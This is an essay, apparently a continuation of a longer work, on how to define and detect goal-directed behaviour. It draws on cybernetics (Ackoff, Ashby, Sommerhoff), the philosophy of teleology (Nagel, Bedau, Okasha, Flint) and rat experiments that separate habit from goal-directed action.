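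In his rejoinder, Taylor accepted that he should have given his own account of purpose. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when it comes from a desire for something still in the future and a belief that the behaviour will bring it about. This account easily covers the case of the lost keys. It also means that a torpedo's successful course corrections, however many, would show that it has a purpose only if they were evidence that it has beliefs and desires. Taylor added that in 1917 the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had examined virtually the same thesis as Rosenblueth and Wiener's, using thermostats and steam-engine governors as examples.

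### Ackoff's table

C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff, both trained as philosophers, took up the subject the same year in *Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics*, published in the journal *Social Forces*. Ackoff later moved into management science and drew up a general classification of systems. It classifies systems by whether they have a choice of means and of ends, and its definitions do not include feedback.

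Ackoff (1971), in *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, starts from the causes of a system's changes. A *reaction* is a change for which some other event is sufficient, like a light coming on when someone flips the switch. A *response* is a change for which the other event is necessary but not sufficient, like a person turning on a light because it is getting dark. The person could have sat in the dark. Ackoff then sorts systems by whether their behaviour and its outcome are fixed, determined by events or chosen:

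| Type of system | Behaviour | Outcome | Ackoff's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-maintaining | Variable but determined | Fixed | A heating system with a thermostat |
| Goal-seeking | Variable and chosen | Fixed | An electronic rat that solves mazes |
| Multi-goal-seeking and purposive | Variable and chosen | Variable but determined | A computer that plays tic-tac-toe and checkers |
| Purposeful | Variable and chosen | Variable and chosen | A human being |

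A *state-maintaining* system reacts in only one way to any given event but differently to different events, and all its reactions produce the same state. The heater turns on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Ackoff says such a system has the function of maintaining its state, but he reserves the word "goal" for the types below it in the table. Rosenblueth and colleagues, by contrast, considered machines with this kind of control purposeful.

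A *goal-seeking* system can respond differently to the same event in an unchanged environment until it produces a particular outcome. When the electronic rat hits a wall, it turns right. If that way is blocked, it tries the opposite direction, and if that is blocked too, it goes back. Ackoff adds that it can solve any solvable maze this way. That claim is too strong, because a rat that turns only at walls would run past an opening in the side of a corridor and could go back and forth between the two ends forever.

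A *purposive* system pursues different goals in different circumstances, and those goals have something in common. For example, a computer that can play several games chooses its moves to try to win whichever game someone picks for it. A *purposeful* system also chooses its goals, and can change them even when its circumstances stay the same.

This suggests that an observer can tell a state-maintaining system from a goal-seeking one by leaving the same obstacle in place, rather than blocking one route after another, and seeing whether the system tries something else. A thermostat in a room with a broken window keeps the heater on for as long as the room is cold, while the electronic rat changes direction when it is blocked.

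The same distinction applies to the program that fixes a bug with a stored patch picked at random. It varies its output whether or not the last patch worked. If it ran the tests after each patch, tried another patch when they failed and stopped when they passed, it would fit Ackoff's definition of a goal-seeking system.

Ackoff's distinction between reacting and choosing is less firm than his table suggests. The rat needs some internal record of which directions it has already tried. If we count changes in that record as events, the rat reacts in only one way to each combination of wall and record, much as a thermostat does to each temperature. Whether the rat chooses its behaviour then depends on whether the observer takes that record into account.

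### Why is a compass state-maintaining?

Ackoff also lists a compass as state-maintaining, because it points to magnetic north in many different environments. If a hiker turns the case to the left, the needle swings to the right relative to the case, and vice versa. The compass meets all of Ackoff's conditions because the movements differ, each suits the change that caused it, and the outcome is the same.

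Earlier in the same paper, he calls a compass a static system, one in which nothing changes, because it virtually always points the same way. Both descriptions are possible because he lets the researcher decide which properties count as the system's state. The needle's direction relative to the Earth stays almost constant, while its direction relative to the case changes whenever the case turns.

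Rosenblueth and colleagues would probably have classed the compass as a passive object, because the needle has no energy source of its own and the Earth's magnetic field turns it. They would therefore never have asked whether it had a purpose. The compass resembles James's iron filings. If someone puts a bar magnet beside it, the needle turns towards the magnet and stays there. A thermostat-controlled heater has its own source of energy and can make up for an open window, but if someone holds a match under the sensor, the heater turns off and the room gets cold.

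These examples show how easily a system can meet the description "fixed outcome, variable behaviour". The compass, the thermostat and, on a generous reading, the patient on the drip all belong in Ackoff's first row, although he does not use the word "goal" for any such system.

### Ashby's homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from changes that a thermostat could not. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* dates it to 1947 and describes it as four connected units that searched for a pattern of electrical currents in which the whole would resist outside disturbances.

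Each unit had a needle that could swing to either side, and the needle's position controlled the current the unit sent to the others. The currents from the other units moved the needle in turn. With some settings, these loops corrected a disturbance, so a needle returned to the middle after an experimenter pushed it aside. With other settings, the loops amplified the disturbance, and the needles ran to the ends of their range.

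Ashby added a second mechanism for that case. When a needle stayed too far from the middle, a switch in its unit stepped to a new setting, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch stepped again every few seconds until the needles settled. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which makes 390,625 combinations. Ashby used the term *ultrastability* for this ability to change settings until the system is stable.

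The homeostat could therefore recover even if someone reversed one of its connections, unlike Levine's thermostat, which could not recover when wired to an air conditioner. A homeostat in its place would let the temperature drift out of range, then change its own settings at random until the temperature came back. It would not need the model of the air conditioner that Levine thought necessary. But it would have to search again each time, and the room would stay cold during the search.

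Blind search also slows down sharply as more settings have to be right at once. If half of all settings work for a single unit, the unit needs two tries on average. A machine that needs four such settings to be right at once needs 16 tries on average, and one that needs twenty needs about a million. A large machine can avoid this only if its parts can settle separately or it can keep the settings that already work.

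In Ackoff's terms, the homeostat is goal-seeking because it responds to the same event, a needle out of range, with one setting after another until the needle is back in range. Asaro notes that this model of goal-directed search became central in artificial intelligence.

### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

The homeostat is one mechanism for compensating. The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff wanted to define compensation independently of its mechanism, and in *Analytical Biology* (1950) he proposed a relation he called *directive correlation*.

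An anti-aircraft gun of the kind Wiener worked on illustrates it. At the moment of firing, a plane starts to turn left or right. The shell takes ten seconds to arrive, so the gun has to aim at where the plane is going to be:

| | Gun aims left | Gun aims right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Plane turns left** | Hit | Miss |
| **Plane turns right** | Miss | Hit |

Sommerhoff's definition has four parts. The start of the turn is the *coenetic variable*, an earlier event that influences both the plane's later position and the gun's aim. The later position is the circumstance the gun must deal with, the aim is the response, and the hit is the outcome, which Sommerhoff calls the *focal condition*. The gun's aim is directively correlated with the plane's position if the two would match and produce a hit for every value of the coenetic variable in some range, and different values in that range require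 different aims.

Let c be the coenetic variable, E(c) the circumstance and R(c) the response. For every c in the range, E(c) and R(c) together must produce the outcome. Some mismatched pairs, E(c) with R(c′) for a different value c′, must fail to produce it, or the response would not need to vary. A gun that always aims left hits every plane that turns left, but because its aim never changes, the aim isn't correlated with anything.

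The definition therefore depends on what would have happened if the plane had turned the other way. Even a hundred hits on planes that all turned left would not show this. An observer has to see how the gun responds to both turns or know enough about the gun to work out what it would have done.

This also resolves the difficulty about feedback in the 1943 paper. The frog's position before the strike determines both where the frog is when the snake arrives and where the snake aims, so the strike is directively correlated with that position even though the snake receives no signal on the way. If the frog jumps during the strike, its position changes but the snake's aim doesn't, so the strike isn't directively correlated with the jump. A homing torpedo's path is directively correlated with the target's movements both before and after launch, because the torpedo keeps receiving signals. Feedback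 is therefore one way of achieving directive correlation, and is needed only for changes that come too late to anticipate.

Whether the machine that an engineer aims at a lamp has directive correlation depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. The machine alone has none, because moving the lamp does not change its course. But if the engineer looks at the lamp and re-aims the machine before each run, the engineer and the machine together have directive correlation.

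## Does a marble that always rolls to the bottom of a bowl have a goal?

Sommerhoff was one of several mid-century writers who tried to define goal-directed behaviour without mentioning minds. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed a simpler criterion, *plasticity*, in work that Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* dates to 1947. Plasticity, much like equifinality, means reaching the same outcome from different starting positions or by different paths.

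The philosopher Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with *persistence*. A system is persistent with respect to an outcome if, within limits, it adjusts its behaviour when something threatens to prevent that outcome. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) gives the example of a falcon hunting over a field. Wherever it starts, it heads for any prey nearby, which is plasticity. If the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way, it changes course, which is persistence. A system can have one property without the other. A pigeon that could fly home from any town in the county, but didn't correct its course when a crosswind blew it off, would be plastic without being persistent.

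Nagel's main example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. The philosopher Mark Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* gives a simplified version in which the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When someone drinks a large glass of water, the kidneys work faster and the muscles release less. When someone sweats, the opposite happens. The level therefore returns to 90% after large or small disturbances in either direction.

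Nagel wanted a test that an observer could apply from outside. As Okasha recounts, Nagel rejected the view that every goal needs an intention, because a tadpole turning into a frog has no intentions. He also rejected the biologist Ernst Mayr's view that goal-directed processes follow an evolved program, mainly because people judge that a process has a goal without seeing its program. Okasha thinks this objection confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people recognize that it is. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash, for example, even though the rash is only a symptom of the disease.

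### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl passes both of Nagel's tests. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone pushes it away, it rolls back. Close to the bottom, the force on the marble is roughly

F = −kx

where x is its distance from the centre and k depends on its weight and the curve of the bowl. The minus sign means that the force always points back towards the centre. A damped pendulum, which friction gradually slows down, comes to rest at its lowest point for much the same reason.

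Bedau uses the term *equilibrium systems* for systems that tend towards a steady state or a state of rest. Some, such as the system that regulates water in the blood, are goal-directed, but many don't seem to be. He calls the task of telling the two kinds apart the equilibrium problem.

One response is to accept that the marble has a goal. Nagel thought this would make the concept of a goal useless, because it would apply to almost every process. Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. If a fault makes a thermostat hold a room at 12 degrees when the dial is set to 20, the thermostat is plastic and persistent with respect to 12, so its goal would be 12. Someone who agrees with Rosenblueth and Wiener that a machine's goal can differ from its builders' purpose can accept this more easily.

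Another response is that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in where it ends up. Bedau points out that an animal nobody has discovered would then have no goals. And someone who cared about the marble reaching the bottom would thereby give it a goal, which seems wrong.

### Can a further condition exclude the marble?

Nagel, following Sommerhoff, added the requirement that the variables governing the system be independent, meaning that, within certain limits, any value of one is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. Nagel did not make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau goes through the possibilities, along with some later repairs. Bedau distinguishes *deflecting forces*, which push a system away from the outcome, from *restoring forces*, which bring it back.

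Suppose we require that at least two independent variables govern the system. Bedau grants that this excludes the marble and a simple pendulum. But a pendulum hung from a rubber band passes, because its length changes with the temperature, which can't be worked out from the strength of gravity. A pendulum hung from a balloon also passes, because air pressure changes its altitude and so slightly changes the pull of gravity. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal, so meeting the requirement isn't enough to show that a system has one. A marble in a bowl floating on a choppy pond meets it too.

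Requiring at least two independent *restoring* forces doesn't solve the problem either. It does separate an ordinary pendulum, which temperature and air pressure don't bring back, from the water level, which the kidneys and the muscles both help to restore. But Bedau describes a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob towards its lowest point, so this pendulum meets the condition, yet adding a magnet doesn't give it a goal. The condition is also too strict, since it would exclude a homing torpedo that steers with a single rudder.

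A defender could reply that gravity and magnetism do not work together, and require the restoring forces to be coordinated, but Bedau's objection would still hold for the simplified account of Nagel's own example. In that account, the kidneys and the muscles each respond to the water in the blood, but not to each other. The requirement therefore excludes Nagel's example if coordination means responding to each other. If responding to the same thing is enough, the magnetic pendulum also meets the requirement, because both of its forces depend on the bob's position. The real physiology might be better coordinated than this.

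Nagel may instead have meant that the deflecting forces must be independent of the restoring ones. The marble fails this condition, because how far a push moves it determines the force that brings it back. But the kidneys fail it too, because their work depends on how much someone drinks. If it didn't, the body's water level would drift. Persistence requires restoring forces to match deflecting ones, so the condition excludes most of the systems Nagel wanted to keep. That objection seems decisive to me as stated, and Nagel revised the condition after the philosopher Andrew Woodfield criticised it.

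Nagel's revision allowed the forces to match as long as the system itself brings the match about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and swing outwards as it speeds up, which closes the steam valve. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms, so the match depends on how someone has connected the parts, not on laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the bowl. If someone shatters it or slices off its sides, a push no longer produces a force that brings the marble back. The comparison holds up well, since both systems can also be reversed. A mechanic can connect the governor so that it opens the valve as the engine speeds up, and someone can turn the bowl over so that the marble rolls off.

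The last proposal, which Bedau takes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick, is that the causal connection between deflecting and restoring forces must not be simple and direct. Bedau answers with an elaborate pendulum, a steel bob on a rubber band above an electromagnet in a chamber without gravity. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature, which changes the length of the band.

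This counterexample is less convincing than the others. The waterfall and the traffic make the background complicated, but neither responds to the bob's position. When something pushes the bob aside, the magnet still pulls it back directly. To make that connection indirect, Bedau would need something like a sensor that detects the bob's position and a motor that moves it back. But the device would then be a control system much like a thermostat, and it would no longer be obvious that it has no goal. Still, the proposal doesn't say how indirect the connection has to be, so it is too vague to settle the matter.

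### Does the outcome have to be good for something?

Bedau concludes that no amount of complexity will make a pendulum goal-directed. He suggests that the marble has no goal because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone or anything.

Bedau tests whether value makes the difference by adding it without changing how the marble moves. Imagine an animal whose organ of balance contains a marble-like object in a bowl-like one, or people who use a marble in a bowl to measure how stable a surface is. In both cases, the marble has a function and belongs to a larger system that has a goal. Bedau argues that the larger system's complexity can't explain this, because a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

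Bedau uses "good for" to mean that the beneficiary has interests of its own, whatever anyone else thinks of it. Water is good for a plant in this sense, but not for the whirlpool in a draining bath, even though the whirlpool would stop without it. He treats value as necessary for having a goal but not sufficient, and in a note he allows that this condition may be met if someone only believed or intended that the behaviour would be valuable.

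Bedau's proposal explains why people readily speak of purposes in the animal's balance organ but not in the kitchen bowl. It doesn't help an observer predict anything, because the marble rolls the same way in both. If training left an AI system steadily pursuing an outcome that nobody intended and that benefited nobody, Bedau would also have to say that the system had no goal, unless it had interests of its own. Yet anyone dealing with the system would need to know what it was pursuing.

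Judging a system's goal by what benefits it can also give the wrong answer. Freshwater plankton move up and down over the course of a day. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's claim that their goal is to keep the light around them fairly constant, which experimenters can establish with artificial lights. Wright thought the benefit was a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it is more likely to be something like avoiding predators. On either view, the plankton benefit from something other than the constant light itself.

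### Does the system have to represent the end?

Okasha distinguishes goal-directed systems from things like the marble by what happens inside them. A system can produce goal-directed behaviour by having an inner state that represents the end, comparing it with the actual state and reducing the difference. The representation need not be conscious. A marble has no such inner state, so this proposal excludes it.

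Okasha doubts that any purely behavioural definition will work, partly because behaviour doesn't settle which goal a system is pursuing. People are also much less persistent than Nagel's examples. When an action fails, they sometimes try another, but sometimes they change their goal or give up. Okasha thinks philosophers count human action as goal-directed because it comes from a representation of the goal, not because it resembles the regulation of body temperature.

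It is hard to decide what counts as a representation. The dial on a thermostat might represent 20 degrees, and the height of the float in a cistern a water level. Development is a harder case, because the tadpole's genome would have to represent the adult frog, which Okasha regards as controversial. If the standard examples share no inner feature, he thinks we should conclude that they don't form a natural kind, and that people may be projecting goals onto some of them.

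If Okasha is right, plasticity and persistence can still be evidence of a goal, just as a rash can be evidence of measles. The marble would then be a false positive, because gravity and the slope of the bowl bring it back whether or not it represents the bottom.

### Could the marble have a very small goal?

The biologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock accept that the marble is goal-directed, but only slightly. In *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (2024), they explain plasticity and persistence by what they call *field theory*, in which a large external structure, the field, guides a smaller thing inside it. The sound around a ship guides a homing torpedo, and the concentration of food in the water guides a bacterium. Because the field is present wherever the smaller thing goes, the smaller thing can start from many places (plasticity) and recover after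 being knocked off course (persistence).

Gravity plays this role for the marble. Mayr called such processes, which simply follow natural laws, "teleomatic", and gave the name "teleonomic" to processes with a built-in program. A falling rock and a cooling piece of iron are also teleomatic (Babcock and McShea, 2023, *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*). Field theory replaces this division between living and non-living things with differences of degree.

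It also revises three other distinctions. Goal-directedness needs both mechanisms and a field that the mechanisms alone don't provide. The field is always external to what it guides, but it can be inside the organism, like the chemical gradients that guide cells in an embryo. Human intentions are not a wholly separate kind of goal-directedness.

The degree of goal directedness depends on how many nested levels of structure there are and how many different systems run in parallel. The marble has only one level, whereas a dung beetle has many. The beetle uses the Milky Way to roll its ball of dung in a straight line away from the pile, where other beetles might steal it. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) describes experiments in which beetles became disoriented when small head shields blocked their view of the sky. Babcock and McShea think the beetle must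 also have a separate system for steering round obstacles.

Critics call theories like this too broad. Babcock and McShea answer that their concept of a field is no more permissive than the concept of a mechanism, which philosophers of science use without much complaint. Their reply defends the concept of a field but doesn't show that counting levels measures goal-directedness. Bedau's elaborate pendulum has many more parts than a marble in a bowl, but the extra parts don't make it better at reaching an outcome. The count would have to include only structure that helps guide the system.

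In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) measures degrees by behaviour instead. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from a large set of configurations, the basin of attraction, into a smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies. Billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and a satellite does not, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push.

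One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly changes x in the direction that reduces (x² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program runs, it still converges on 1.414. Flint describes the basin as every number the computer can store, but it is smaller than that. A guess of −1, for example, leads to −1.414, which makes (x² − 2)² just as small.

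Flint considers a system a more robust optimizer if it can recover from more kinds of perturbation and from larger ones. A ball in a valley recovers from changes in its position and speed, but stops rolling if someone turns it into a cube. With a robot to make sure the ball reaches the bottom, the system can also cope with a barrier, because the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint also asks whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few numbers in the robot's memory might, but no microscopic change will make the ball roll to a different place.

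Flint treats goal-directed agents as a smaller group within optimizing systems, and puts a growing tree outside that group, so his definition doesn't imply that the marble has a goal. He acknowledges that his idea of an optimizing system is close to the mathematical idea of an attractor, a set of states towards which a system tends to move. *Defining optimization* calls attractors "boring optimization", because people usually care about optimization that is surprising or impressive. A theory that allows degrees can reflect that reaction by giving the marble a low score, but someone who wants to know whether a system has a goal still has to decide how high a score is enough.

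### What if there is a ridge in the way?

The robot in Flint's valley suggests a stricter behavioural test, in which an observer could require a *detour*: the system must first move away from the end state to get round an obstacle. The marble's return to the bottom is weak evidence of a goal because an observer can predict it from the slope. A detour would be better evidence if the observer would have predicted from the slope that the marble would get stuck.

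Suppose a ridge is glued across one side of the bowl and a marble is placed at rest just above it. To reach the bottom, the marble would have to roll along the ridge or climb over it. If the ridge curves upwards at both ends, the marble stays where it is, like James's filings against the card. A pendulum with a board in its path also stops short. The square-root program has the same limitation because it only moves downhill. A similar program searching for the lowest point of (x² − 1)² + 0.3x, starting at x = 1, would settle near 0.96, even though the lowest point is near −1.04, on the other side of a hump.

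The marble has to start at rest because the effects of momentum can look like a detour. A marble released high on the side may roll over a low ridge, and a pendulum swings past its lowest point and up the other side. Both climb using energy gained on the way down, not because they are finding a way around an obstacle.

The test doesn't suit every system. The water content of blood is a single number, so it can't take a detour around an obstacle. An observer could instead disable one of the ways the body regulates it, for example by stopping the muscles from releasing water, and see whether the kidneys compensate. But the magnetic pendulum passes this version of the test without finding another route. If someone removes the magnet, the pendulum still has a second restoring force, gravity, which brings the bob back.

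Some systems without goals also make real detours. When engineers dam a river, the water spreads back up the valley, away from the sea, until it is high enough to spill over the lowest point of the rim. It does this behind any dam, even one in a place that has never had one before. A marble can also get past its ridge if someone keeps shaking the bowl, because it will eventually jump over and settle at the bottom.

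A stored detour, like the one the delivery robot might have had, would also pass the test, and so would some simple rules. A toy car that always keeps its right side against a wall will get out of many mazes without a record of where the exit is. Even the hunting detours of the *Portia* spider, which look planned, may come from a simple visual rule.

| System | Returns after a push? | Gets round a new barrier? | What explains the detour |
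| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marble at rest behind a ridge | Yes | No | – |
| Pendulum with a board in its path | Yes | No | – |
| Marble in a shaken bowl | Yes | Eventually | Random movement |
| River behind a dam | Yes, if someone scoops water to one side | Yes | Water keeps arriving and rises |
| Robot with one stored detour | Yes | Only the barrier its programmer expected | A stored instruction |
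| Robot that plans with a map | Yes | Yes, if any route is open | A search for a route to the destination |

Whether a system is moving away from its end also depends on how the observer measures distance. When the delivery robot turns back from the crates, its straight-line distance to Room 12 increases, but the shortest open route there gets shorter with every metre it travels. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, measure persistence as a tendency to move towards the goal more often than chance would predict. If an observer used straight-line distance for that measure, a successful detour would lower the robot's score.

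Getting around an obstacle is evidence of a goal only if a system without a goal would probably have failed to get past it. The crates would probably have stopped a robot that replays stored movements, but anyone who understands how water fills a valley expects the river to get past the dam.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama add requirements about how behaviour begins and ends. A goal-directed action must start in a way that relates it to a particular goal, and then compensate for perturbations or switch strategies. It must also end appropriately, for example when the system recognises success and moves on, or gives up for a good reason. The marble lies still whether it is at the bottom of the bowl or behind the ridge. The delivery robot puts down the parcel and goes back to the loading bay when it reaches Room 12, but not when it meets the crates. A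 programmer could store that difference too, but it gives an observer something else to check when a detour alone is ambiguous.

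## How do experiments on animals separate pursuing an end from habit?

To find out what goal the delivery robot has, an observer can only change its surroundings. With a hungry rat, an experimenter can also change how much the animal wants the food it is working for. Until around 1980, psychologists made little use of this and mostly changed the route to the food instead.

### Tolman's two marks of purpose

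The American psychologist Edward Tolman wanted to describe purposes in animals without guessing what they feel. In an autobiographical sketch reprinted in Ritchie's *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964), he credits his Harvard teacher Ralph Barton Perry with the idea that behaviour is "both persistent and docile". An animal is persistent if it keeps trying, in one way or another, until it reaches a particular outcome. It is docile if it is teachable, dropping worse routes for better ones over repeated attempts. Tolman's example was a cat that Edward Thorndike shut in a box. The cat clawed and pushed until it happened to open the door, and on later trials it got out sooner.

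Persistence alone is a weak mark of purpose. *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, by Tolman's rival Clark Hull, quotes an analogy by the behaviourist Albert Weiss. A raindrop may fall from leaf to leaf and then run over or under the ground, but virtually every drop eventually reaches the ocean. Docility excludes the raindrop, because no drop gets there faster for having made the trip before, but it excludes little else. Francis Irwin's review of Tolman's *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* accepted that experiments can show both persistence and docility in *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism.

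The cat's progress can also be explained without mentioning what the cat was after. Thorndike thought that a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and the movement that came just before the result. Hull developed this idea into a mathematical theory. Suppose a hungry rat hears a tone, presses a lever and gets food. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) explains that for Hull, the food strengthens the link between the tone and the press by reducing the rat's hunger. After enough repetitions, the tone sets off the press even when the rat is barely hungry. Psychologists call such a link a stimulus-response habit. A rat that learns this way is docile, since it gets better at reaching the food, but once trained it only repeats a response.

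### Did the rats learn movements or places?

In 1930 D. A. Macfarlane published a test of whether rats learn a maze as a chain of movements, each set off by the feel of the one before. Macfarlane taught rats to swim through a flooded maze to food, then added a floor just under the surface so they had to wade. Wading uses different movements from swimming and feels different, so if the rats had learned such a chain, the change should have broken it. The floor disturbed the rats briefly, but they went on taking the correct turns.

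This is evidence against the rat having learned a chain of muscle movements, but it could still have learned a chain of turns. A rat that had learned "left, then right, then left" could make those turns by swimming or by wading. Whether it did the same thing as before again depends on how the observer describes the behaviour.

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish used a maze shaped like a plus sign to test whether rats more easily learn to go to a place or to make a particular turn. They released rats sometimes from the north arm and sometimes from the south. In one task the food stayed in the same arm, so the rats had to turn one way from the north and the other way from the south. In the other task they moved the food so that the same turn always led to it. The rats learned the first task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that learning to head for a place is simpler for a rat than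 learning a turn.

Blodgett and McCutchan's version tests whether a rat has learned a turn or a place. During training, the rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm, which means turning right. All successful rats behave alike at this stage. In the form of the test researchers commonly use now, the experimenter then releases the rat from the south arm. A rat that has learned the turn goes right again and ends up in the east arm, which shows output consistency. A rat that has learned the place turns left and reaches the west arm, which shows end-invariance with means-variability.

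Goodman reviews decades of these experiments and finds that which kind of learning dominates depends on the amount of training, what the rats can see around the maze and how stressed they are, among other things. Learning places relies mainly on the hippocampus, and learning turns relies mainly on the dorsolateral striatum. In an experiment that Mark Packard and James McGaugh published in 1996, most rats went to the place after one week of training and repeated the turn after two weeks. When the experimenters numbed part of the striatum after the second week, the rats went to the place again, so the longer training had not erased what they knew about where the food was.

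A rat that goes to the right place may simply be approaching a landmark. Blodgett and McCutchan put one landmark outside their maze, a ten-inch reflective disc. A rat that had learned to approach the disc would reach the food from either side, much as an acoustic torpedo reaches a propeller by steering toward its sound.

Tolman's best-known evidence that rats can vary their means is a shortcut experiment, also from 1946. Rats learned a roundabout path to food. The experimenters then blocked that path and opened a fan of new ones, and more rats chose a path leading close to the food than any other. Critics noted that a lamp had stood near the food throughout, so the rats may have headed for the light. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of attempts to repeat the experiment, Duvelle and Grieves find that it replicates poorly and offers little evidence that rats take shortcuts.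 The plus maze is therefore better evidence than the shortcut experiment that rats can vary their means.

### What if the animal no longer wants the reward?

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for calling an action goal-directed rather than habitual. As Okasha sets them out, the action must depend both on whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and on whether the action causes that outcome. This is a narrower use of "goal-directed" than Nagel's. An insect flying towards a light would probably meet Nagel's conditions, but animal psychologists contrast such instincts with goal-directed action.

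Experimenters test the first criterion by *outcome devaluation*, in which they make the reward worthless to the animal after it has learned how to get it. Christopher Adams and Dickinson reported the classic version in 1981. Their rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind for free. The experimenters then made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had developed an aversion to the earned pellets pressed it less than the others. Since both groups had been ill, illness alone couldn't explain the difference.

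*Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) describes the procedure in rats that had learned to work for food pellets and for a vanilla-flavoured sugar solution. On one day the researchers gave each rat one of these rewards for 15 minutes and then injected it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The next day the rat got the other reward and a harmless injection of salt water. After five of these two-day cycles, half the rats avoided the pellets and half avoided the sugar solution. The rats could not reach a lever during these sessions, so they could not learn that pressing leads to nausea.

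The rats are then tested without rewards, because a rat that pressed and got a nauseating pellet could learn not to press even if it had only a habit. Without rewards, a rat can press less only by combining two things it learned separately: that pressing brings pellets, and that pellets are now bad. On Hull's account, the food strengthened the link at the time but isn't part of what the rat learned, so making the food nauseating later shouldn't change how much the rat presses.

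Rats sometimes behave as Hull would expect. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned to press one of two levers depending on which signal they received. The researchers then made half of them dislike the pellets, and these rats ate far fewer. But in the test without rewards, they pressed the correct lever about as much as the rats that still liked the pellets. When the researchers brought the pellets back, they pressed less than the others.

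The rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets still pressed levers for them, though they would have refused to eat them. They also chose the right lever for each signal, but getting pellets no longer explains this behaviour. Their output was consistent without the goal an observer would naturally have named. The rats might have had some other goal, such as hearing the lever click, but a habit explains the pressing without one. It also explains why the pressing declined once it was followed by nausea-inducing pellets.

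An animal can fail the test on one action while another action still reflects what it wants. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that a nausea treatment had turned against the reward kept pressing the lever at the usual rate but went to the food tray less often than rats that still liked it. So a rat can press the lever out of habit while, in the same session, its visits to the tray depend on whether it wants the food. The less frequent tray visits also rule out the possibility that the nausea treatment had failed.

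Failing to detect an effect of devaluing a reward doesn't establish that an animal is acting from habit. *Ethanol Seeking by Long Evans Rats Is Not Always a Goal-Directed Behavior* compares three groups of rats, two working for sweetened alcohol and one for sugar solution alone. Within each group, some rats received lithium chloride paired with the reward, to devalue it, and others received the two separately. Pairing reduced pressing in the sugar group (P = 0.026) and in one alcohol group (P = 0.039), but not detectably in the other alcohol group (P = 0.53). These results don't establish that the last group had a habit while the other two had a goal, because the effect of devaluation did not differ significantly when the researchers compared the groups directly (P = 0.25 for the type of reward and 0.16 for how the rats earned it). The effect in the last group may just have been too small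 to detect with about thirty rats.

### Does the action have to cause the reward?

For Dickinson's second criterion, experimenters weaken the link between action and reward, which they call *contingency degradation*. The strength of the link is

ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

Suppose the rat gets food with probability 0.05 in any second when it presses, and never otherwise, so ΔP is 0.05. The experimenter then starts delivering free food with probability 0.05 in every second without a press. ΔP falls to 0, and the rat can get as much food by sitting still. A press still brings food as often as before, so a rat in which food simply strengthens the preceding response has no obvious reason to stop. A rat that is sensitive to whether pressing makes a difference should press less.

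In 1980 L. J. Hammond reported that thirsty rats pressed a lever for water less often when free water made pressing pointless. One alternative explanation is that free rewards draw the animal to the tray, which leaves less time for pressing. Experimenters can check this by using two levers that earn different foods and giving only one of the foods for free. Trips to the tray should interrupt pressing on both levers. If the rat mainly stops pressing the lever that earns the free food, it has learned which action produces which food.

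Okasha thinks the second criterion demands too much, as several philosophers and biologists had argued before him. An animal might act on something like a desire and a belief without being able to learn that a particular action causes a particular reward. Okasha prefers to call behaviour goal-directed when it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, though he admits that this is vaguer. His is a good objection to using the criterion as a definition, but it matters less if the criterion is only evidence, because an animal that passes has still done something that a simple habit doesn't explain, even if some animals that fail also have goals.

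### Does practice turn an action into a habit?

The usual view is that actions start out goal-directed and become habits with practice. This view comes largely from an experiment that Adams published in 1982. Rats that had earned 100 rewards by pressing a lever pressed less after the reward was devalued, while rats that had earned 500 did not.

"Practice" here could mean the number of responses or the amount of exposure to the reward. *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse* states that the amount of exposure, not the number of responses, influences the result of devaluation. Its mice eventually had to press about 20 times for each reward and could earn at most 30 rewards in a session, so a mouse could press about 600 times in a session while gaining little experience of the reward.

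How the animal earns the reward also affects how soon a habit forms. On a *ratio schedule*, the reward comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing faster earns more. On an *interval schedule*, it comes for the first press after a certain time, so pressing twice as fast may earn hardly anything extra. Interval schedules tend to produce habits sooner, perhaps because the rat has less experience of its pressing making a difference. In the alcohol experiment, the only group of rats that did not detectably respond to devaluation had earned alcohol on an interval schedule, though the direct comparison with the ratio group was inconclusive.

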